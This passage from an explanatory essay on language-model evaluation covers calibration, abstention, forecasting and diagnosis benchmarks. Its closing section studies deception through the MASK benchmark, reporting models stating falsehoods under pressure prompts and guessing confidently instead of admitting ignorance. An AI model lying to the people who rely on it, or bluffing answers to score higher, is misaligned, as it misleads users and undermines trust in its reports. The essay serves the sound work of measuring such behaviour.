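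On questions without knowable answers, strong models usually gave a confidence of 25%, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct far more often than that. Perhaps the true answers were often the most plausible options. The prompt also defined 25 as random guessing, so the models may have identified the type of question and repeated that number without estimating how likely their guess was to be correct.

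### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess when they could admit ignorance. Some errors are nearly unavoidable after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's mathematics implies that the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

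Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses and ranks higher, with an average of 70 correct answers and 30 false ones.

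The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering under ordinary grading. Under the new rule it loses 0.6 points, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should admit that it doesn't know. In the example with 100 questions, the honest model still scores 60 and the guesser falls to −20.

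The instructions have to state the penalty. Otherwise, a model has no way to tell whether guessing or declining to answer will score better, and the ranking partly depends on which models' habits happen to suit the hidden rule. But once the threshold is announced, the test also measures how well a model follows instructions. If a model answers a question it has a 60% chance of getting right when the threshold is 75%, it may have overestimated its chances, or it may have judged them correctly and ignored the rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing results across several thresholds. Asking for a probability as well would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

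Three categories are also crude. A wrong drug dose and a wrong middle name are penalized equally, and a model gets no credit for a useful partial answer or a clarifying question. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* raises a more practical objection: companies also use benchmarks as showcases, and new scoring rules would upset the rankings, so it isn't clear that anybody has a reason to adopt them.

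### Results when wrong answers cost points

At least one widely used index now penalises errors. It began with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the implied confidence threshold is 50%.

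When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score for answering nothing. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, more than the top scorer, Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows very different results by December 2026. This version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The first three columns below follow from the published scores, and the last is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining or answering partially.

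| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | False answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (original questions) | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original questions) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

The net score rose enormously because the models knew far more, but these figures show no sign that they became better at recognising what they didn't know. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models, since a wrong answer probably looks especially convincing on the questions they still fail. Still, Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

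Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the current list. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate isn't impressive by itself. On the older questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking. If a user needs 90% confidence, the penalty is 9, and Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. Fable might well abstain more often if the instructions stated such a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated.

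In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this test 15% of the weight in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding false answers for 5%. This brings the penalty into a mainstream ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped, but the formula can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Fable 5.2 fails on 21 of every 100 questions and gives false answers to 12 of those. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, it would have 12 false answers among 20 failures, so its false-answer rate would rise from 57% to 60%. That rise would lower its index score by slightly more than the extra right answer would raise it. A fixed penalty for each false answer wouldn't have this problem.

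### Questions that nobody could answer

A model may be unable to answer a question because it can't recall a fact it could have known, or because the question has no answer or leaves out something the answer depends on. One question in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the question leaves out the dog's weight.

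This benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, is too vague or concerns events after the model's training ended. Some are GSM8K problems with everything before the final question deleted. Tina's problem would be reduced to how many sodas are left, with no mention of how many she bought or who drank them. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

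The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. In the Llama family, models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, although larger models usually answer many more factual questions correctly.

Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even on maths, where reasoning training normally helps. Letting one of these models reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't increase abstention, and sometimes reduced it. Another experiment followed a model through successive stages of training. Abstention dropped at the stage that rewarded only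 answers a program could verify, which is good evidence for Kalai and colleagues' claim that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to tell the user. A prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain considerably more often, without causing them to refuse many answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues think the models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that models can often recognize when they should abstain but have learned to answer anyway.

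Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human judgements only 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The tested models are also old. The 24% drop comes from two pairs of them and may not apply to current models, whose developers have known about the problem for more than a year.

### Training models to state better probabilities

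Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. A simple reward is

reward = y − (y − p)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier penalty. Without the first term, a model could earn full marks by giving wrong answers and saying 0% each time.

Lee and Lee have the model state a second probability, that its reasoning is sound, and penalise it when this is high but the answer is wrong. They trained models on maths and tested them on other subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on the unfamiliar questions was 0.50 with ordinary training and 0.16 with their method, and accuracy barely fell. But the chance that a right answer had more confidence than a wrong one rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. The model had mainly learned to be less confident about everything,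 which makes it more like model A than model B. For Qwen3-8B, the same chance rose more, from 0.55 to 0.69.

Finlay and colleagues train a model to estimate its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target for each estimate. The early estimate should match the share of several attempts that succeed, and the late one should match whether this particular answer is right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved ECE on maths problems compared with the best method that used a single estimate. It also improved calibration on two of three sets of unfamiliar questions.

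### When the true probability is known

All these tests compare each probability with a single outcome. If a model gives a company a 12% chance of default and the company defaults, the estimate may still have been correct. Forecasts of real events have the same problem, and researchers can only deal with it by averaging over many cases.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invent small worlds whose rules they know completely. One imitates peer review, one corporate credit, and one an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. Each case is a short memo that reveals some of the facts. The researchers compute the exact probability by summing over every hidden state of the world that fits the memo.

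The audit shows how this works. The worker files reports under 16 random letters. Half the time it secretly replaces one of these letters with the secret one, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret letter lies between a and h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the worker is leaking, the letter there is certain to fall in that range. If it isn't, the chance is 8/26. Since leaking and not leaking were equally likely to begin with, the probability of a leak is

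1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34, or about 76%

The models don't know the rule. They see 25 other memos with their outcomes and have to work out the relationship. Dai and colleagues score the stated probability q against the true probability p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This penalty is zero when q equals p and grows quickly with overconfidence. For the memo above, it is 0.08 for an answer of 90% and 0.55 for 99%.

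The comparison, published in October 2026, covers eight ordinary language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. Each model judged 900 cases per world. The ranking changed with the subject, even though the format and scoring stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was best at credit and leaks. The decision models usually gave the best value for money.

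More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 with no example memos to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna may have relied on accidental patterns, since each memo contains eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission. In the credit world, both models improved with more examples.

Knowing the true probabilities also let the researchers check the calibration metrics. They scored those probabilities with a stricter metric related to ECE, which looks for miscalibration within subgroups. The correct result is zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried. A small calibration error on an ordinary benchmark may therefore be due entirely to chance.

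These worlds are artificial, and their memos follow fixed templates. A model that understands real peer review very well could still do badly because the invented committee weighs things differently. The test measures both how well a model learns a new relationship from examples and how well it judges its own uncertainty.

### From trivia to incomplete evidence

If a model is well calibrated on trivia, its confidence partly indicates whether it has recalled a fact correctly. An agent with a search tool can save time by looking up only the facts it has low confidence in, and a user can check the answers that come with low confidence.

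Judging incomplete evidence is a separate skill, in which the model has to notice what is missing, decide how much it matters and avoid filling the gap with an assumption. In the prednisone example, a model could be rightly certain about how to calculate a dose and still overlook that nobody has mentioned the dog's weight. AbstentionBench found this unevenness in models of the same generation, which were excellent at recognising open questions but very poor at recognising missing details. Lee and Lee's results were also uneven, with confidence that was informative on maths but much less so on other subjects.

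Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good judgement in a medical diagnosis or a business decision. A model that assigns high confidence to wrong facts will also base its judgements on them, so bad calibration on trivia is stronger evidence of poor judgement.

A better test would remove evidence from a case one piece at a time and check whether the model's confidence changes by the right amount. ProbabilityBench makes this possible. In its leak audit, an auditor who knows the exact secret letter and finds it at the relevant position should be 96% sure. If the auditor knows only a range of four letters that includes it, this falls to 87%, and with a range of eight it falls to 76%. But the comparison of 16 models used only the middle level of evidence, so it doesn't show whether their confidence would fall in the same way.

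## Forecasting events and gathering information

Nobody can compute the true chance of a real event such as a coup or an interest rate cut, as they can for events in invented worlds like those of ProbabilityBench. But researchers can ask a model to forecast many real events, wait, and measure how accurate its forecasts were on average. This tests how well the model judges incomplete evidence. Simulated medical cases test more directly how well it chooses what evidence to look for when each piece takes time or money to get.

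### Why old questions leak their answers

Models can memorise the answers to public benchmarks such as GSM8K, but not the answer to a question about next month's inflation, because it doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to wait for that answer, though, and by the time a question about next year resolves, the model that answered it may be obsolete.

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers can ask a model to forecast a past event as if it hadn't happened yet. The most obvious problem is that the model's training text may include the outcome, and telling the model to ignore that information doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid this by using only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

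A search tool can still reveal the answer. An article from before the event may have been edited since, or its page may list newer headlines. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Someone who asks today whether Silicon Valley Bank would fail in March 2023 probably chose that bank because it did fail. A model could do well on such questions by assuming that any bank they mention is in trouble. Replays are less likely to have this problem if they use questions that people wrote before the outcome was known.

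The Financial Times had an AI system forecast past US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, starting from November 2024, with controls for the model's knowledge cutoff. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, reports that the system did about as well as the market. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions, too few to detect a small difference between the system and the market.

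### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

ForecastBench avoids replays by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger, Bastani and colleagues gave an initial set of 1,000 questions to dozens of models. They also collected forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters, people selected for their accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

Each round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people bet on or forecast the same event. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

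Forecasters also see the platform's price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36% means the platform's users collectively give the event about a 36% chance. The superforecasters saw these prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the Brier score into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

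Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. One who gives 80% to every event that happens and 20% to every event that doesn't has an index of 80.

Forecasters who join at different times get different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If that price is 60% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which is negative because they did better than the market. The leaderboard averages these scores, adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and converts the result to the index.

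The index can therefore change even when a forecaster's performance doesn't. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters had a market score of 80.3 and the best AI system had 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, because the market questions had become harder on average and this changed the conversion. Index scores are comparable only if they come from the same date.

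### The claim of parity

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

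The institute tested whether each system's score was consistent with the system being exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system were just as accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable 14% of the time. That is weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence of equality, since a small or noisy test can easily miss a real gap. To establish parity, the institute would need to show that any gap is probably too small to matter.

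Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions. On a preliminary leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical comparison with later AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot, so the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

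Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the claim, but its objection to the old human baseline is reasonable. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while developers have kept improving their systems. Good Judgment says superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and it cites experiments in which teams beat individuals.

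Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Several thought a win wouldn't mean much, because many questions reward access to data and developers enter so many systems that one may eventually win by luck.

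But the comparison also favours the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. This matters less for Cassi's system, which itself consists of several models.

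### Humans and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots (two-sided p = 0.935).

That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from a six-point lead for the professionals to a lead of nearly six for the bots. Bots have still clearly improved, since their team trailed by 17.7 and 20.0 points in the first two quarters of 2025. Good Judgment said in July that the professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin", but that is no longer true. The best individual forecasters still seem to be human, as professionals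 took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

Bots have also done well in open tournaments, but their ranks can be misleading. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also placed 33rd, in the bottom half. Most of the people it beat had answered far fewer questions.

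Newer bots have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

### What a copied price would score

ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, but the market price in the prompt is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A model could get a respectable score by repeating the price, without any information about the event itself.

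Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what that score would be. The price in the prompt is ten days older than the one ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty, so it is slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which both prices were known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, a difference of about 0.0076. The average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769 in August 2026, so a copier would score

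100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

This makes the other market scores easier to interpret:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

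Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecaster that just copies the market price. The models that the institute runs itself did hardly better than a coin flip when they weren't given the price. They did far better when they were given it, but would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus then tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, to see whether any had beaten the market by more than chance would explain. The lowest p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. With so many tests, a few entries will look good by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. For a single entry to pass, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. None passed, and 442 did significantly worse than the market.

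The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the newer price, although Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the price forecasters were shown in the prompt. Against the price in the prompt, each entry's result would improve by about 0.0076 on average, and Cassi's lead would grow from 0.022 to about 0.030. The newer price is a reasonable standard for a system that can look it up online, but the superforecasters and Cassi probably added more to the information in the prompt than the headline result suggests.

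It's also debatable whether these two need such a strict correction. Dominus notes that other people had singled them out before the analysis, so they weren't just the luckiest of 527. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the human comparison since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' edge may therefore be more trustworthy, despite its higher p-value, but it is based on only 57 resolved questions, all forecast on the same day.

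Matching the superforecasters does not show that a system has skill beyond the market. If every forecaster copied the market price, they would all score the same and none would add any information. The data are also too noisy to rule out that a system that appears level with the superforecasters has no such skill. A system that scored exactly as well as the market, with the same uncertainty as Cassi's score, would trail the superforecasters by 0.0173, with a standard error of about 0.012. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.08, so the system would count as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on market questions.

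A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and a good independent forecaster would also usually be close to the price on those questions. The Financial Times replay offers more direct evidence of copying, because the AI system wrote in its reasoning that it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

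Good Judgment says that superforecasters, in contrast, have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. One success like this shows very little. If the market was at 92%, a forecast of 100% had a squared error only 0.0064 lower than the market's. If there had been no cut, its error would have been 0.1536 higher, so a forecaster who makes such forecasts needs 24 successes to make up for one failure.

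Which of these abilities matters depends on the user. An investor who can already see the market price needs a system that improves on it, while a company trying to predict whether a supplier will miss a deadline usually has no market price to start from. The institute's own models did poorly without market prices, but they also lacked the search tools that systems like Cassi's use, so their score of 51.5 is weak evidence of how well the best systems would do. A separate leaderboard shows results without prices, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

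### Paying for each piece of evidence

A forecasting system with a search tool needs almost no time or money to read dozens of articles. But much real judgement involves deciding whether information is worth getting. In medicine, for example, a test can cost money, take days or hurt the patient. ARC-AGI-3 tests a version of this decision, since every exploratory action lowers the score.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, swelling near the tonsils and bleeding haven't improved with antibiotics. The person or AI system being tested can ask questions and order tests before giving one final diagnosis.

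A language model called the gatekeeper has the complete case file and reveals only what the doctor specifically requests. At first it answered "Not Available" when a doctor ordered a test that wasn't in the file. This hinted that the doctor was on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians checked 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

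A second language model grades the diagnosis from one to five. A grade of four or more counts as correct and means that treatment would stay largely the same as with the true diagnosis. Unlike exact matching, this method accepts different names for the same disease. The model's grades agreed well with those of physicians. In four of the five disagreements, physicians thought the model had been too strict.

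The simulation also adds up costs. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system. Questions asked in a row count as one visit, which ends when the doctor orders a test. Ten questions in a row cost the same as one, so keeping an interview short doesn't improve the score.

### Microsoft's results in Science

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks the others' work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*.

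MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 36% right when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from the paper in which the diagnosis depended on choosing the right test. The patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, with scurvy as a possible cause. It ordered a vitamin C test, which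 confirmed the diagnosis.

A test is useful if its result would differ between the diseases still under consideration. Suppose a doctor gives a nerve disorder an 80% chance and scurvy 20%. A test that is abnormal in nine out of ten patients with either condition leaves those chances where they were, however expensive it is. Suppose instead that a vitamin C test comes back low in 95% of patients with scurvy and 10% of those with the nerve disorder. After a low result, the chance of scurvy is

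0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 70%

A cheap test has made the less likely diagnosis the leading one. But the doctor has to think of scurvy before ordering the test, so the 83% reflects both the system's skill at gathering information and its medical knowledge. Physicians did much better with reference works than without them, which suggests that knowledge of unusual diseases accounts for a good part of the score.

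Comparing the same model with and without the five roles better shows what the choice of tests contributes. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of cases right on its own, at an average cost of $7,850. In MAI-DxO it got 79.9% right, at an average cost of $2,397. The roles hardly changed its accuracy but cut the cost by more than two thirds, apparently by helping it avoid tests it didn't need.

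The system might already know the cases, since the journal published them between 2017 and 2025. Replaying old forecasts has the same problem. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases as a hidden test, partly because many were published after the models' training ended. This precaution becomes less effective as new models are trained on more recent text.

Microsoft compared its system with individual generalist physicians, so their scores don't measure how well a hospital would do with the same patients. In practice, a generalist with a baffling case would ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. The gap between the system and the physicians was also smaller on the more typical cases, which are closer to what most doctors see. It was 33 percentage points on those cases instead of 47.

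Gathering information is easier in the simulation than with a real patient. The gatekeeper answers from a complete file, in clinical language, whereas a patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to mention heavy drinking. Someone has also already examined the patient and recorded the findings. The simulation ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the patient would have received better treatment or recovered sooner.

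Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Unlike the simulated cases, new patients won't come with a known diagnosis, so when the system and a physician disagree, the researchers may have to follow the patient for months to find out which assessment was correct.

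## Testing whether a model deceives

Researchers can't distinguish a lie from a mistake without evidence of whether the model believed its answer. They can check a diagnosis against the patient's file and a forecast against what happened, but these checks only show whether the answer was correct.

### Knowledge that looks like honesty

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, measures how likely a model is to repeat plausible misinformation. It doesn't test whether the model knows the information is false, so a model that repeats a popular myth may just not know better. Developers have still often treated it as a test of honesty.

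Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that even larger models then did better. Neither change is much evidence about the models' honesty.

Other tests have the same problem. *Safetywashing* (2024), which shares several authors with the MASK paper, compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer can then present a model that merely knows more as a safer one, which is what the title refers to.

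### Asking about the same fact twice

MASK is designed to separate honesty from accuracy by asking a model about a fact with and without pressure to misstate it. One such fact is that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020.

The neutral prompt asks for the rate. The researchers repeat it three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. "Belief" here means a stable answer, so the test doesn't depend on whether models believe things the way people do.

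The pressure prompt, written by a person, gives the model a reason to answer falsely. For example, it might assign the model the role of speechwriter for a government that boasts of having nearly ended poverty. Others give the model confidential facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, or ask it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood.

Another language model then identifies the claim in each response, and a program compares the claims. If the tested model answers 11.4% when asked neutrally but gives the rate as 4% in its speech, it has lied. If it answers 4% both times, it is honest but inaccurate. If the speech doesn't state the rate, or the neutral answers are inconsistent, the example counts as neither honest nor a lie.

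Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, 1,000 of which they published. The table below shows the results for five of the models. Its last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

| Model | Accuracy | Lied | Honest | Neither | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 44% |
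| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 51% |

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. MASK therefore doesn't just measure knowledge, which is an advantage over TruthfulQA.

It's less clear that larger models are less honest. Small models often have no stable belief to contradict, and when Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, the negative correlation between size and honesty weakened. The correlation disappeared on a stricter measure, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a single lie as failure. It's safer to conclude that making models larger didn't make them more honest.

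On the stricter measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in ten attempts on 42.1% of the examples. If every prompt had the same 26.6% chance of producing a lie on each attempt, that figure would be about 95%. So the model lied repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on others, much as agents in METR's data repeatedly succeed at some tasks and repeatedly fail at others.

The prompt writers tested their prompts on models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers filtered for prompts that had drawn a dishonest response, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. On 150 examples that people also labelled by hand, the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

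### Whether evasion counts as honesty

Ren and colleagues define a model's honesty score as the share of examples on which it does not lie. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied least of all the models and scored 87%, mainly because it was so often evasive or had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, although it was explicitly honest more than three times as often as Llama.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark* proposed dividing the number of honest answers by the total number of honest answers and lies, as in the last column of the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scores well above the other models. But this measure ignores evasion, so a model that evaded 99 questions and answered one honestly would score 100%.

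How much evasion matters depends on the situation. A press officer who declines to comment misleads nobody, but a seller who stays silent about a cracked engine block may well deceive the buyer. MASK tests only explicit false statements, so a model that deceives by withholding true information can get a high honesty score.

In newer results on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished examples, the best models score about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%, compared with 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and 60.1% for GPT-4o. Evasive answers and missing beliefs count toward these scores and make up roughly 25% to 35% of the results. A score of 95% could therefore mean that a model was explicitly honest only 60% or 70% of the time.

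These models still lie much less on this test than the older ones. But four models share first place, so MASK no longer separates the leaders. The older models are also at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers looked for prompts that some of those models failed.

### Lying in an assigned role

A model told to write as a company's spokesperson might be playing a part rather than lying, just as an actor who plays a doctor isn't lying when the character mentions medical school.

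Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief with the intent that someone else believe it. They didn't check for that intent but tried to build it into the scenarios by avoiding obvious fiction and choosing texts that could mislead someone, such as grant proposals and press statements. This answers part of the objection, because a customer who reads a press statement, unlike a theatre audience, doesn't know that it was written in character.

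But if the user asked for the false press statement, the model is helping the user deceive other people. This is bad, and customers have good reason to care about it, but it's different from a model misleading the user.

Direct requests of this kind can't explain all the results. According to Scale Labs, between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories explicitly ask the model to contradict its beliefs, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. Given the sizes of the categories, that comes to at most about 28% of all prompts. Even if GPT-4o lied on all of those, it would still have lied on about 23% of the rest.

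Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had been truthful. Its reports agreed with the test's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or dishonest. This is weaker support than it seems, because about two thirds of GPT-4o's clear answers were lies, so a model that confessed every time would have agreed with the labels in about 67% of cases. The confessions also fit the objection quite well, since a model that was only playing a role could still admit afterwards that what it said was false.

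MASK is therefore good evidence of whether a model will state falsehoods to the public when its instructions push it to, but much weaker evidence of whether a model would deceive its own user or developer without being asked to.

### Chimpanzees and control conditions

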